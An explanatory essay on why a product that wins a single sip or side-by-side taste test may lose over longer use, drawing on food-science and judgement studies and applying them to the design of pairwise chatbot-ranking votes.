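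The result closest to Dollard's claim comes from earlier work by Cabanac, which Rolls and colleagues summarise in the 1981 paper. He found that 50 grams of glucose reduced people's liking for sugar solutions but not for salt solutions. Sugar solutions also became less pleasant when the glucose went straight to the stomach. The dose is realistic, since about 480 grams of the Dutch orangeade contains 50 grams of sugar. But ordinary Coke and Pepsi both contain plenty of sugar, so a drinker of either would experience some of this effect. The effect could reverse a taste test only if the small difference in sweetness between the two drinks mattered a good deal.

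### When the first rating is a good guide

Short taste tests predict how much people eat to some extent. In 1957, Schutz found that ratings on the nine-point scale predicted how much food American military personnel took and ate when they could have as much as they wanted. The correlations ranged from 0.51 to 0.77. Squaring them suggests that ratings accounted for between a quarter and three-fifths of the variation in consumption. Such ratings are useful to a cook choosing among foods that differ widely in popularity, but probably less useful to a company choosing between two colas that many people can't tell apart.

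*Sweet Taste as a Predictor of Dietary Intake* (Tan and Tucker, 2019) reviewed 17 studies that compared people's responses to sweet samples with what they ate. How well people could detect sweetness, and how intense they found it, had little connection with their diets. How much they liked it predicted diet better, but not consistently. Five studies separated sweet likers from dislikers, and three of them found a link with diet. In the largest, with 418 people, the sweet likers got more of their energy from sugary drinks. Five of the nine studies that did not separate the groups found some association, though not always in the expected direction. Many of the studies were small, and their methods differed too much for Tan and Tucker to combine the results.

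These studies compare different people to see whether those who like very sweet samples also eat more sugar than those who don't. The sip explanation is about how one person's liking changes between the first mouthful and the last. Sweet likers could well drink more cola than everyone else and still prefer, over a whole can, a slightly less sweet cola than the one they liked best in a sip test. The review is good evidence that a brief rating carries some information about eating, but it doesn't rule out people reversing their preference between two similar drinks after a full glass.

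### Two invented drinks

A worked example makes it easier to see when the winner of a sip would lose over a glass. The numbers are invented. On a nine-point scale, people give the sweet drink S a score of 8 at the first mouthful and the milder drink M a score of 7. Each further mouthful lowers their liking for S by 0.30 and for M by 0.05. At mouthful n, the scores are

$$S_n = 8 - 0.30(n-1), \qquad M_n = 7 - 0.05(n-1)$$

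S starts one point ahead and loses 0.25 points of that lead with every mouthful, so the two are level at the fifth. After that, each mouthful of M is more enjoyable than the same mouthful of S. But S is still ahead in total enjoyment because of its good start, and M needs another four mouthfuls to catch up. After nine, both totals are 61.2.

| Mouthful | Liking for S | Liking for M | Total for S | Total for M |
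|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8.0 | 7.0 | 8.0 | 7.0 |
| 5 | 6.8 | 6.8 | 37.0 | 34.5 |
| 9 | 5.6 | 6.6 | 61.2 | 61.2 |
| 15 | 3.8 | 6.3 | 88.5 | 99.75 |

In the Dutch experiment, the median sip of water was about 23 grams, so a 355-millilitre American can holds roughly fifteen mouthfuls. People would prefer S in a sip test and M after a full can. S falls behind M from the sixth mouthful if people remember mainly how the drink tasted at the end, but stays ahead until the ninth if they add up the whole experience.

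The reversal depends on the difference between the two rates of loss. Call the initial lead d and the extra loss per mouthful k. Then

$$n_{\text{liking}} = 1 + \frac{d}{k}, \qquad n_{\text{total}} = 1 + \frac{2d}{k}$$

With d = 1 and k = 0.25, these give the fifth and ninth mouthfuls. If both drinks lose 0.30 per mouthful, k is zero, and S stays one point ahead however much people drink. The preference also doesn't reverse if S loses its appeal quickly at first but then levels off above M, or if people stop drinking before the lines cross. A sweet liker who never tires of S would choose it both times.

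The invented rating for S falls steeply, losing 4.2 points by the fifteenth mouthful. That is about half the width of the scale, whereas Rolls and colleagues found a fall of about a quarter after a whole lunch of one food. If S loses a quarter of the scale over the can and M still loses 0.05 per mouthful, people like the two equally at about the twelfth mouthful. M doesn't catch up in total enjoyment until after the twenty-second, well beyond the end of the can, so S would still give more enjoyment overall. These figures are approximate because ratings from different scales don't convert exactly.

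If S instead starts only 0.2 points ahead, with the same rates of loss, the drinks are level at about the third mouthful and their totals are level soon after the fifth. A preference is therefore easiest to reverse when the products are almost equally good in a sip, and a narrow majority in a paired preference test may well come from a lead that small. This makes the sip explanation more plausible for close rivals such as Coke and Pepsi. But similar drinks probably also lose their appeal at similar rates, which makes k small too.

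### Chatbot answers that wear thin

A chatbot answer behaves like drink S only if the quality that wins the vote pleases people less as the dose grows. The dose could be the length of one answer or the number of answers someone reads in a day. Suppose a model opens every reply with a warm compliment, and voters like it. If users find the compliment charming once but irritating by the tenth reply, they could come to prefer a rival model over an afternoon, even though the first model won the vote. For that to happen, they would also have to tire of the compliments faster than they tire of whatever the rival does, and read enough replies for the difference to overcome the first model's lead.

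Many good qualities in an answer don't obviously work this way. A correct calculation is as useful in the tenth answer as in the first. Regretting a vote after finding a mistake in the answer is also different from growing tired of it.

People also ask chatbots about different things, so ordinary use has more variety than a can of cola. In the food experiments, variety kept people eating, so new topics might keep a model's answers fresh for longer. The habits most likely to become tiresome are those that stay the same whatever the question, such as a stock opening or a fixed layout. Researchers could test this by having one group read many answers from one model and another group read many from its rival, with both groups rating each answer as they read it. Comparing early and late ratings would show how big the winner's lead is at first and whether it lasts.

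## Liking over weeks of use at home

Kinnear (2008), in *Sensory perception of different acidulants in flavoured sports drinks*, describes two hurdles for a food product. People must like it straight away, and they must then keep buying and eating it. A first rating directly measures initial liking, but companies often also use it to predict whether people will keep buying and eating the product. To check that prediction, researchers have to bring people back over days or weeks.

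### Familiarity and boredom

Psychologists call a rise in liking with repeated exposure the mere exposure effect, after Robert Zajonc's theory that people come to like something simply by encountering it again. *How we learn to like* (Hong, 2025), a review of research on unfamiliar foods, explains that a new food raises doubts about its taste and safety, which fade as people get used to it. The effect doesn't require conscious thought, and sometimes one encounter is enough. Liking has less room to rise for familiar foods because people have largely made up their minds about them.

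A fall in liking is usually called boredom. *Complexity, Uncertainty, and Entropy*, a review, describes a hypothesis from Sulmont-Rossé and colleagues that doubt about a product shrinks at the same time as boredom grows. Which has the larger effect may depend on how stimulating the product is at first. If a drink is more stimulating than someone would like, the first few servings should make it more comfortable, and liking should rise. If it was never very stimulating, there is little doubt to remove, and boredom should lower liking sooner.

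The claim that people tire of complex products more slowly rests on the idea that a complex flavour has many parts people can tell apart, so it may be too much on the first day but still interesting on the tenth. There is some evidence for this in *Dealing with Consumer Differences in Liking during Repeated Exposure to Food* (Dalenberg, Nanetti and colleagues, 2014), which reanalysed an experiment in which 53 people ate four snacks over five days. Participants found a candy bar with chocolate and nuts the most complex of the four, and 87 percent gave it steady, favourable ratings. But a candy bar differs from a plain tea biscuit in many other ways, and its ratings may have stayed steady simply because people liked it so much. Four snacks are too few to separate the effect of complexity from that of liking.

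The effect of familiarity is easier to see with a food that people don't know well. *Replacement of Meat with Non-Meat Protein Sources*, another review, describes a ten-week Dutch experiment with chicken, tofu and Quorn, a meat substitute made from a fungus. At the start, participants liked chicken best. Over time, most of those who ate chicken liked it less, most of those who ate tofu liked it more, and a slight majority of those who ate Quorn became bored with it. After ten weeks, the scores for the three foods no longer differed significantly. A company that had tested the foods only once, at the start, would have overestimated chicken's long-term advantage.

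### How far ratings move in a week

Dalenberg and colleagues also ran their own experiment, in which they asked 45 male students to taste drinks in a laboratory on six consecutive days. About half tasted six milky drinks designed for underfed patients, and the rest tasted eight fruit and yogurt drinks from Dutch supermarkets. The students could have up to 100 millilitres of each drink, and they rated how pleasant it was from 1 to 7. Each student's six ratings of one drink formed a pattern, which gave 316 patterns in all.

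The researchers then used principal component analysis to find the main ways in which these patterns differed. How much the student liked the drink overall accounted for 76 percent of the variation, while whether liking rose or fell during the six days accounted for only 7 percent. In the snack experiment, the figures were 85 and 7 percent. Students who strongly disliked a drink on the first day seldom came to love it by the sixth.

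These percentages would probably be less reassuring to a company with two similar recipes. The drinks ranged from some that most students enjoyed to one that most strongly disliked. With a range that wide, even quite large changes in liking leave the order much the same, but two colas would start much closer together, so a smaller change could reverse their order.

Dalenberg and colleagues sorted the patterns into five groups in each experiment. The shares below combine the groups that moved in the same direction.

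| Change in liking | Drinks, six days | Snacks, five days |
|---|---|---|
| No clear change | 41% | 68% |
| Fall | 47% | 15% |
| Rise | 11% | 17% |

Ratings of the drinks often fell, but only by about half a point over the six days. The rises were larger, at about 1.7 points, but they involved drinks that the students had disliked at first. Two groups of snack ratings started at about 6.6 and 6.7 on a ten-point line, so close that a first rating could hardly have distinguished them. One group then fell by 0.58 points a day and the other by 0.05, and by the fifth day they were more than two points apart. Grouping the ratings by how they changed over time exaggerates this difference somewhat, because it puts ratings that fell by chance together with those that fell because people were bored.

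An average can also mislead about whose liking changed. In the original analysis of the snacks, a wholemeal biscuit with chocolate seemed to go from neutral to moderately liked. Regrouping the data showed that the increase came from people who disliked the biscuit at first and ended up disliking it less, while other people's liking held steady or fell.

Dalenberg and colleagues cite Lévy and Köster, who concluded that a single rating is often a poor guide to future liking but that three days of exposure are enough to reveal a marked change in people's final choice. Dalenberg and colleagues recommend at least four days, since some of their groups were still changing between the third and the fourth. A four-day test is much easier to run than a month-long one, but it may not show how people feel after a month.

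### Strong flavours and sweet teas

The sip explanation for New Coke would be more convincing if people generally liked the stronger or sweeter version of a product at first and then liked it less over time. Hong describes several older studies that found roughly this. Drewnowski and colleagues found that ratings fell most for the sweetest soda after repeated tasting. In a study by Tuorila-Ollikainen and colleagues, people at first thought white bread with the standard amount of salt tasted best, but later preferred bread with less. Vickers and Holton found a similar shift from strong iced tea to weak. On the first day of a study by Zandstra and colleagues, people ate least of the bread they liked least, but by the fifth day they ate as much of it as of the bread they had liked best.

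Chung and Vickers tested sweetness over a longer period in *Influence of sweetness on the sensory-specific satiety and long-term acceptability of tea* (2007). They first used a taste test to choose two amounts of sugar for the tea, the amount people liked best and a lower one. For the next six weeks, one group drank the sweeter tea and another drank the less sweet tea. Liking for the less sweet tea rose as people drank more of it. This supports the idea that people undervalue a milder drink when they first taste it, but it doesn't show that the less sweet tea became the favorite, because it started behind and may not have caught up.

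The researchers also hoped that companies could replace the six-week test with a short laboratory test, which would work if people who quickly tire of a tea in one sitting also tire of it over six weeks. They therefore measured this short-term tiring, called sensory-specific satiety, at the end of the experiment, but it did not predict the rise in liking for the low-sweet tea. This is another reason not to treat tiring of a drink in one sitting as the same thing as tiring of it over weeks.

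In that experiment the researchers decided what each group drank. In *Long-term acceptability and choice of teas differing in sweetness* (2007), 28 tea drinkers could choose, which is closer to what people do at home. They first tasted and ranked six teas (three types, each at a low and an optimum level of sweetness). At each of 20 more sessions, they picked a tea, drank it, and rated how much they liked it, how tired they were of it and how satisfied they were with their choice.

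Over the 20 sessions, people came to like the low-sweet teas more and grew more tired of the optimum-sweet ones, yet they did not choose the low-sweet teas any more often. They may have liked the low-sweet teas more than before but still not as much as their favourites. People who tired of one optimum-sweet tea could also switch to either of the other two. The ratings alone could therefore have misled a company about whether its milder tea would gain sales.

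For about half of the participants, liking at the first session significantly predicted which teas they chose later. The others may have changed their minds or never had a strong preference. Someone who likes all six teas about equally can switch every day even if the first ranking was accurate. Chung and Vickers found four patterns of choice, which they called constant switchers, systematic switchers, non-switchers and acquired likers. A good first test might be enough to predict what a non-switcher will choose. An acquired liker, as the name suggests, comes to appreciate a tea over time, which a single tasting could not show.

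These two experiments don't establish that liking always holds up better over time for less sweet products. In *Effects of interval length between tasting sessions and sweetener level*, Son, Hong and Kim studied a new green tea drink at optimum and low levels of sweetener. Eighty people rated both versions over ten sessions and another 162 rated only one, with either one or three days between sessions. Liking rose overall, though the pattern of the increase depended on the sweetener level. In *Children's liking and wanting of snack products*, Liem and a colleague gave children either a sweet or a sour drink every day for eight days. The children liked the two drinks equally at first, but their liking for the sweet one rose while their liking for the sour one stayed the same.

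### Twelve weeks with less and less sugar

A longer trial at the University of Minnesota took a different approach. *Gradual sugar reduction decreases sugar intake without changing product liking* (2026) recruited people who drank sweetened tea at least three times a week. For 12 weeks, the control group drank iced tea with 7.7 percent sugar. The other group started with the same tea, but the researchers cut its sugar by a tenth of the previous week's level every week. After n cuts, the tea contained

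$$s_n = 7.7 \times 0.9^n \text{ percent sugar}$$

If the first cut came in the second week, the tea in the last week contained about 2.4 percent sugar, less than a third of the original amount. The researchers had balanced the two groups for how strongly sweetness affected their liking and how much they wanted to eat less sugar.

Over the 12 weeks, liking fell gradually and by the same amount in both groups, even though only one group's tea had less sugar. If sweetness were the main reason people tire of a drink, the control group should have tired faster, since its tea stayed fully sweet. People may have enjoyed the less sweet tea less but tired of it more slowly, so that the two effects cancelled out. The trial can't rule this out because no group drank the least sweet tea from the start.

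At the end, everyone again compared several teas with different amounts of sugar. The groups did not differ in the sweetness they considered ideal, or in the lowest and highest levels they found acceptable. Inamdar and Vickers (2025) report in *Determining the effect of gradual sugar reduction on liking*, the data record for the trial, that the ideal level had not changed after the gradual reduction, even though people had spent three months getting used to tea with less sugar.

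So a taste test at the end of the trial would have favoured much sweeter tea than the reduction group had been drinking, although that group had liked its tea about as much as the control group liked its sweeter tea. The taste test accurately measured which sweetness people preferred, but it was much less informative about how much they would miss the sugar if it was removed gradually. ConsumerAffairs' *Why your sweet tooth doesn’t fade* describes a similar result from a six-month trial of diets ranging from very sweet to barely sweet, in which people's liking for sweetness stayed the same whatever they ate.

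### A sports drink that lost its lead

The clearest reversal comes from South Africa, where a sports drink maker usually soured its drinks with citric acid. Kinnear and de Kock, in *Effect of repeated exposure on consumer preferences for sports drinks*, made five versions of a lemon and lime drink that differed only in the acid. They matched the versions for sourness, and a trained panel of ten reported no differences between the citric acid drink and the others, according to FoodNavigator's *Repeated exposures may offer better measure of consumer liking* (2011).

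Then 128 consumers, divided into six groups, ranked the five drinks in a laboratory at three weekly sessions. Between sessions, five of the groups each drank 250 millilitres a day of a different version at home, while the sixth took home nothing. At the first session, the consumers as a whole significantly preferred the citric acid drink to those with fumaric acid and Fruitaric acid, a blend. At the second, they had no significant preferences. By the third, they significantly preferred the fumaric, Fruitaric and tartaric drinks to the citric one.

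Two of the home groups came to like their assigned drink less. The people who took home the citric drink ranked it last at the end, and those who took home the fumaric drink ranked it among the lowest, though neither group had shown a significant preference at the start. The groups given the other three versions showed no clear shift. If the groups were about equal in size, each had only about 21 people, so the researchers could easily have missed a moderate change.

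The result shows convincingly that a first ranking can fail, but it is less clear what the company should have done about it. Citric acid lost its lead overall, which is a reason to consider another acid. But the people who drank the fumaric version every day also tired of it, so customers might have done the same if the company had switched. To find the drink people tire of least, researchers would have to compare how much each group still liked its own drink after the same number of bottles, because a ranking against four drinks that people had hardly drunk in the meantime partly measures their wish for a change.

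The drinks were also very similar. Differences too small for the trained panel to report seem to have mattered to ordinary consumers after two weeks. De Kock and her colleague suggested that subtle differences in taste may become more evident with repeated exposure. If so, a single test would be least reliable when manufacturers are deciding whether they can replace one ingredient without customers noticing, which is the decision they face most often.

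### Asking people to predict their own taste

A quicker alternative to a long test would be to ask people at the first tasting whether they expect to get tired of the product. Kahneman and Snell (1992), in *Predicting a changing taste*, tested how well people can predict such changes. They distinguished between what people choose, how much they enjoy it, and how much they expect to enjoy it. Participants ate ice cream every day for a week in a pilot study and plain yogurt in the main study, and listened to short pieces of music in both. Before the week began, they predicted how their liking would change.

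People most often expected to like the food or music less by the end of the week. They often predicted this even when they came to like it more, or to dislike it less. The changes that individuals predicted had little or no correlation with the changes they experienced. People seem to believe that repetition generally makes things less enjoyable, but this belief is of very little use in predicting how their liking for a particular food or piece of music will change.

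In the same experiments, tastes were fairly stable overall, although individuals differed a good deal in how far their liking moved and in which direction. Someone's liking on the first day can be a reasonable guide to their liking a week later, even if they can't predict which way it will move. Asking people how much they like the drink now is therefore more useful than asking how they will feel about it in a month.

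People also overestimate how bored they will get when they do ordinary shopping. *Is variety the spice of life* gives the example of someone who likes strawberry yogurt best but buys some vanilla for the week as well, and ends the week with too much vanilla left when they would have been happy with more strawberry. This is a reason for caution about Gladwell's thought experiment with a case of cola, because readers who imagine drinking the same thing for weeks will probably overestimate how tired of it they would get.

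### The same products in a booth and at home

*The Impact of Mood, Familiarity, Acceptability, Sensory Characteristics and Attitude*, a study of chocolate, expresses the common view that home use tests capture "stabilised use rather than a first impression". This is true only if people use the product for a while. Many studies that compare home tests with tests elsewhere ask for only one tasting in each setting, so they are a good way to measure the effect of setting but a poor way to measure how liking changes over time.

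During the pandemic, when many laboratories had to move their tests into people's homes, researchers at Cornell University compared laboratory and home testing. Shi, Stelick and colleagues (2021), in *On the validity of longitudinal comparisons of central location consumer testing results*, gave 79 people the same three snack bars in a tasting booth and at home, at least a week apart. Some people started in the booth and others at home. Both tests had the same instructions and questions, and each took about 20 minutes. The participants did not know that the bars were the same both times.

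The chocolate bar scored 0.46 points higher at home on the nine-point scale. The honey and cinnamon bars' scores did not change significantly, and location had no significant effect across all three bars. People also found fewer faults with the bars' flavour and texture at home, which Shi and colleagues attribute to a less analytical frame of mind. Participants reported no significant difference in comfort or worry between the two places, so the results did not support another explanation the researchers considered, that people were more at ease at home.

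Shi and colleagues then combined their results with earlier ones in a meta-analysis, a statistical summary of several studies, covering 28 comparisons of individual foods. Home scores were 0.41 points higher on average. This difference matters to a company that compares this year's home test with last year's laboratory test, or that requires every new product to score at least 7. But if every product gains 0.41 points at home, the same product will score highest in both settings.

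Uneven gains can change the ranking, but a bar that gains 0.46 points while its rivals' scores stay the same overtakes only those that were less than 0.46 points ahead. The meta-analysis doesn't report how often this happened, because it combined differences in scores, not changes in rank. Among the older studies that Shi and colleagues list, some found that ratings differ between the two settings, some found no difference, and others found that it depends on the product.

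*Comparison of a central location test versus a home usage test* (Zhang, Jo and colleagues, 2020) studied powdered vanilla protein drinks. In the central location test, 160 consumers rated ten drinks that the researchers had mixed. In the home test, consumers mixed and rated nine of the drinks themselves, three a week for three weeks. Scores were again higher at home, but the same drink scored highest in both tests, and the same drink scored lowest. The central location test found more differences between the drinks. Only the home test showed that thickness made people like a drink more and that an astringent, mouth-drying quality made them like it less. A company could have identified the most-liked drink from the central location test but would have learned less about why people liked it.

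Setting made even less difference in *Consumer acceptance of cheese, influence of different testing conditions*, a Norwegian study by Hersleth, Ueland and colleagues (2005). In it, 87 people rated six cheeses in a laboratory, at a central location and at home, in different orders. Neither the place nor the amount of social contact had a significant effect on the ratings. The researchers suggest that this may be because people knew the type of product well, had similar expectations in all three places and did not eat the cheese as part of a meal. A home test that changes only the place may leave out much of what makes home different. The time of day can matter too. In *Comparison of Home Use Tests with Differing Time and Order Controls* (Lee and Lee, 2021), people who tested six snacks at home preferred to eat them in the evening, after most tasting laboratories have closed.

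The largest analysis of home testing found no more random variation in home tests than in laboratory tests. Home tests have a reputation for unreliable data, which would make changes in rank hard to interpret. European Sensory Network's *Makes people feel more at ease* reports that the network's members pooled 245 data sets from 19 countries, and that there was 9 percent less random variation when people followed the laboratory procedure at home. Many of the members sell such tests, so they had reason to welcome the finding, although the statistician in charge, Anne Hasted, worked for a company that doesn't run consumer tests. The analysis compared how consistent the ratings were and doesn't show whether the same products won in both settings.

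The strongest warnings come from the perfume industry, which often asks people to judge a scent from one sniff. *First impression versus extended usage* compares sniff tests and home tests of the same perfumes and concludes that the sniff tests can be misleading. *Improving consumer fragrance testing* also reports that the two methods "can sometimes produce quite different conclusions", and recommends home tests for companies trying to identify a winning fragrance. These findings are plausible because a perfume changes on the skin over several hours and the wearer has to live with it all day, but "sometimes" is too vague to show how often the two methods disagree.

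Reversals are uncommon in the published studies. None of the three direct comparisons of bars, protein drinks and cheeses reports that a different product won at home. Over days or weeks, gaps usually shrink, as with chicken and tofu, or ratings drift without changing what people choose, as with the 28 tea drinkers. Rankings did reverse for the sports drinks, the salted bread and the iced tea, and each time the competitors were close variants of one product. Companies are most likely to rely on taste tests when comparing such variants, so reversals may be more common in practice than in these studies. Nobody has published the share of all taste-test winners that are still ahead after a month at home, so the question can't be settled yet.

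## Choosing between two samples side by side

Someone with two cups in front of them can notice differences they would miss with only one. Psychologists call judging two options side by side joint evaluation, and judging each one alone separate evaluation. People sometimes prefer one option in joint evaluation and the other in separate evaluation, even when the amount, place and time are the same. This matters for colas and chatbots because people usually choose by comparing but use one product at a time.

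### A torn cover and 20,000 entries

Hsee (1996), in *The Evaluability Hypothesis*, asked 116 students to imagine shopping for a second-hand music dictionary with $10 to $50 to spend. One dictionary had 10,000 entries and looked like new, while the other had 20,000 entries and a torn cover. Students said how much they would pay after reading about either both dictionaries or only one. Those who read about both offered more for the larger dictionary, but among those who read about only one, the smaller, undamaged dictionary got higher offers.

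The gap between the separate groups was weak evidence on its own, since chance would produce a gap that large about one time in ten. But the change in preference between joint and separate evaluation was far too big to be due to chance.

Hsee's explanation is that some qualities are hard to judge without a comparison. Few students know whether 10,000 entries is a lot for a music dictionary, but anyone can tell that a torn cover is a defect. A student who sees only one dictionary therefore judges it mostly by its cover. A student who sees both can easily tell that one has twice as many entries.

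He found the same pattern when 112 students set a salary for a computer programmer, and when 202 students priced a CD changer, which holds several discs. The students setting salaries knew what a good grade average was, but not how many programs in an unfamiliar language called KY would count as a lot of experience. Those pricing the CD changer could judge its capacity more easily than a figure for its sound distortion. *Preference Reversals Between Joint and Separate Evaluations of Options* (Hsee, Loewenstein and colleagues, 1999) gives the average offers.

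| Option | Judged together | Judged alone |
|---|---|---|
| Programmer: 70 KY programs, grade average 3.0 out of 5 | $33,200 | $26,800 |
| Programmer: 10 KY programs, grade average 4.9 out of 5 | $31,200 | $32,700 |
| CD changer: 5 discs, 0.003% distortion | $228 | $212 |
| CD changer: 20 discs, 0.01% distortion | $204 | $256 |

The CD changer reversal disappeared when Hsee told another group of students that distortion in most machines ranged from 0.002 percent at best to 0.012 percent at worst. These students offered more for the machine with better sound whether they saw both machines or only one. Among those who saw only one, the average offer was $222 for the machine with better sound and $177 for the other.

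People can judge an option well on its own if they know the usual range. A regular cola drinker can compare a new cola with hundreds of earlier ones, and may judge it much the same way with or without a second sample beside it. A second sample should make more difference to someone trying an unfamiliar kind of drink, because they have fewer earlier drinks to compare it with.

Separate evaluation does not always give the right answer. Hsee (1998) had people judge two sets of dinnerware. One had 24 intact pieces, and the other had the same 24, seven more intact pieces and a few broken ones. Among people who saw only one set, those shown the smaller one judged it more favourably, while people who saw both preferred the larger one. The comparison led to the better choice here, because the larger set still has more pieces after its owner throws away the broken ones.

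### The larger chocolate

Comparison does more harm when it draws attention to a difference that people will barely notice later. In *Distinction Bias*, Hsee and Zhang (2004) argue that people comparing two options tend to overestimate how much a difference of degree will affect their happiness. People are much better at predicting the effect of a difference between something good and something bad.

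In their first experiment, 249 students imagined trying to sell a book of their own poems on campus. One group compared four possible sales figures and predicted, on a scale from 1 to 9, how happy they would be with each. Each of the other four groups considered only one figure.

| Copies sold | Happiness when comparing all four | Happiness when considering one |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.66 | 2.18 |
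| 80 | 3.34 | 7.14 |
| 160 | 6.26 | 7.57 |
| 240 | 8.54 | 7.86 |

Students who compared the figures thought that selling 240 copies instead of 80 would make them 5.2 points happier. The groups that considered one figure each differed by only 0.7 points. But selling 80 copies instead of none made less difference to the students who compared than to the others. When Hsee and Zhang replaced sales with a professor's grades, the two sets of answers were nearly identical, presumably because students know how good a B is without seeing the other grades.

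The table may exaggerate the problem. Students who rate four scenarios on one page have a reason to spread their answers across the scale, and nobody in this experiment sold a book. A second experiment, with 360 students, compared predictions with real experiences. Students who compared four reading tasks expected to be happier after reading 25 positive words, such as "love", than after reading ten. Those who read one of the lists were no happier after the longer one.

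In the third experiment, Hsee and Zhang gave students at a Chinese university a real choice between writing about a failure in their lives while eating a 15-gram chocolate and writing about a success while eating a 5-gram one. About 65 percent chose the failure and the larger chocolate. Other students were given one of these options without knowing about the alternative, and rated the experience from −4 to +4. Those who wrote about a failure gave an average rating of −0.71, and those who wrote about a success gave an average of 2.41.

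Students who had chosen for themselves showed a similar gap. Those who took the larger chocolate rated the experience 0.09 on average, and those who took the smaller one rated it 2.61. This comparison is less reliable than the one between the groups that had no choice, because people who choose to write about a failure may differ from people who don't.

Students who chose for others overestimated the appeal of the larger chocolate and underestimated how unpleasant it would be to write about a failure. They expected the larger chocolate to be 2.2 points more enjoyable than the smaller one, but it was no more enjoyable. The two memories differed by 4.5 points, when the students had expected a difference of 2.7.

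Anvari, Olsen and colleagues later repeated two of the experiments in *Misprediction of affective outcomes due to different evaluation modes*. They replicated the book-sales result, but the *Distinction Bias* entry in FORRT's online record of replications lists the overall outcome as mixed. The original experiments lasted minutes, so they are much better evidence about judging something alone than about living with it for months.

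Hsee and Zhang suggest that people choosing between options should imagine having each one by itself. They describe a man who compared two pairs of loudspeakers in a shop and bought the ugly pair because it sounded slightly better. At home he had nothing to compare the sound with, but he saw the speakers every day and soon moved them to the basement.

### Chatbot answers together and apart

A chatbot voter may be in much the same position as the man in the shop. Suppose one answer to a question about Lisbon suggests eight good places to visit and another suggests six. The longer list may win the vote, but a tourist who received only the shorter one would probably be just as happy. Recommending a museum that has closed is a different kind of problem, because it will matter to the tourist even without a second answer to compare.

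The voter has to notice the mistake, though, and a second answer can help. If one chatbot dates a treaty to 1912 and the other to 1921, the reader knows that at least one is wrong and can look it up. Someone who sees only one date has little reason to doubt it. Side-by-side voting may therefore give too much weight to small differences in thoroughness or polish, but it can also help voters catch errors they would miss when rating a single answer.

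Arena's votes can't show how large either effect is, because its text ranking includes no ratings of single answers. Arena could measure this by letting people type their own questions as usual, then randomly showing some two answers and others one. Everyone would rate the answers they saw on the same scale. If a model did well in pairs but not alone, the comparison would be the likely cause, since the questions and the time spent would be similar in both groups.

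It would also help to have experts and beginners rate answers in their own field. By Hsee's reasoning, a programmer who has read thousands of solutions should need a second answer less than a beginner does. If removing the second answer changed beginners' ratings a good deal but not programmers', his explanation would fit chatbots as well as CD changers.

### Twenty-one features or seven

People can also regret a choice because the quality that attracted them becomes a burden. Thompson, Hamilton and Rust called one version of this "feature fatigue" in a 2005 paper. Their three studies used digital audio and video players and, according to CBS News, groups of 130 to 190 undergraduates.

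AcaWiki's *Feature Fatigue* summarises the designs. In the first study, participants thought that players with more features would be harder to use, but they still preferred them. In the second, they chose the features for a player themselves, and most added a lot. In the third, the researchers compared people's opinions of players with few, a medium number or many features before and after using them. Ease of use counted for more after people had tried the product, and what the product could do counted for less. In one of the studies, people were at first more inclined to choose a video player with 21 features than one with seven, according to MIT Sloan Management Review's *Which Features Increase Customer Retention?*

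Robert H. Smith School of Business' *Feature Fatigue Research Proves Simpler Products Are Better* (2006) reports that 66 percent of people preferred the model with the most features when they judged by features alone. After people had used a virtual player on a computer, 56 percent preferred a simpler model.

These figures show a clear shift, but not a general dislike of features. If 56 percent preferred a simpler model, up to 44 percent may still have preferred the one with the most features, which could even have remained the most popular of the three. The business school also takes the two percentages from different studies, so they don't show how many people changed their minds.

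The students expected extra features to make a player harder to use, but they gave this too little weight until they had to work the controls. According to *Test-drive* (2007), Hamilton and Thompson later found that people think more concretely after using a product than after reading a description of it. But a short trial may have its own bias, because people are slowest with a new device at the start. Someone annoyed by 21 features on the first evening may have learned the useful ones within a month and be glad of them.

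Feature fatigue probably affects chatbot votes less than subscription purchases. Someone comparing subscriptions may look at lists of features, such as image generation and voice calls, without trying any of them. An Arena voter reads two answers, which is closer to trying the product. According to CBS News' *Defeating Feature Fatigue*, the researchers similarly recommend that companies let people experiment with prototypes before giving an opinion.

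People may judge an answer differently once they use it. A chatbot that offers twelve ways to organise a kitchen may look more capable than one that recommends a single way, until the user has to pick one and carry it out. To test this, researchers could ask people to choose between two sets of instructions on first reading, then have a different group follow each set and rate it.

### A preference between identical cups

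Many tasters state a preference even when both samples are the same, as they did with the cola in cups marked S and L. Without the letters, those tasters might have split evenly, and the result would have looked the same as if they had tasted two different drinks that people like equally.

People have good reasons to state a preference even when both samples are the same drink. When a tester asks which sample is better, the question suggests that they differ. Two sips from the same bottle may also taste slightly different, because the drink has warmed up or the first sip has affected how the second tastes. A person can therefore honestly prefer one sample even though the recipe is the same.

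These answers dilute the preferences of people who can tell the samples apart. If d is the share of tasters who can tell them apart, q is the share of those people who prefer A, and everyone else guesses, then A's share of the total is

$$P = dq + \frac{1-d}{2}$$

Suppose 40 percent of people can tell the samples apart, and 62.5 percent of them prefer A. That gives A 25 percent of the votes. The other 60 percent split evenly, which gives A another 30 percent, so A wins with 55 percent.

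But the same 55 percent could mean that everyone can taste the difference and 55 percent prefer A, or that only 10 percent can taste it and they all prefer A. A company might reasonably treat these cases differently, because 45 percent of customers would rather have the other drink in the first case, while 90 percent wouldn't notice the change in the second.

Testers can remove some of the guesses by letting tasters say they have no preference. But people can still pick a side when they taste no difference, and some may use the extra option to avoid a hard decision. Testers can find out how common guessing is by adding a control pair, in which both cups contain the same drink. If 40 percent of people choose each cup and 20 percent report no preference, then 80 percent state a preference even though the drinks are identical. A similar result for two different recipes would be no reason to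 think that people can tell them apart.

How testers count people with no preference can considerably change the size of a win. The table uses 100 chatbot voters with the same abilities and tastes as in the example, so 25 prefer A, 15 prefer B and 60 see no difference. The last column converts the votes into points with the Bradley-Terry formula.

| What the other 60 do | Votes for A and B | A's share | A's lead in points |
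|---|---|---|---|
| All guess | 55 to 45 | 55% | 35 |
| Half guess, half skip | 40 to 30 | 57% | 50 |
| All skip | 25 to 15 | 62.5% | 89 |

If the ballot has a tie button and the operators count each tie as half a win for each model, the lead stays at 35 points however many of the 60 press the button. But Arena discards skips in the battles it starts inside ordinary one-model chats, so the same two models could look further apart there than in its older battles, even if voters' opinions were identical. Arena could test this by randomly giving some users in these chats a tie button and others a skip button.

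Identical control pairs are harder to arrange for chatbots than for colas. Cups of cola in a taste test are meant to look alike, but most voters would notice something odd if a website showed them the same text twice. The website could instead show two answers from the same model, which usually differ because chatbots choose some of their words at random.

A vote between two answers from the same model might be sensible, because one may contain an error that the other doesn't, but it wouldn't show that one model was better. The share of clear votes in these pairs would give Arena a baseline for pairs of different models. If voters picked a winner in 70 percent of same-model pairs and 72 percent of pairs between two close rivals, most of the decisions between the rivals would probably reflect luck in the particular answers. Thousands of votes would average out this luck, so the ranking could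 still be accurate even though each vote provided very little information about the models.

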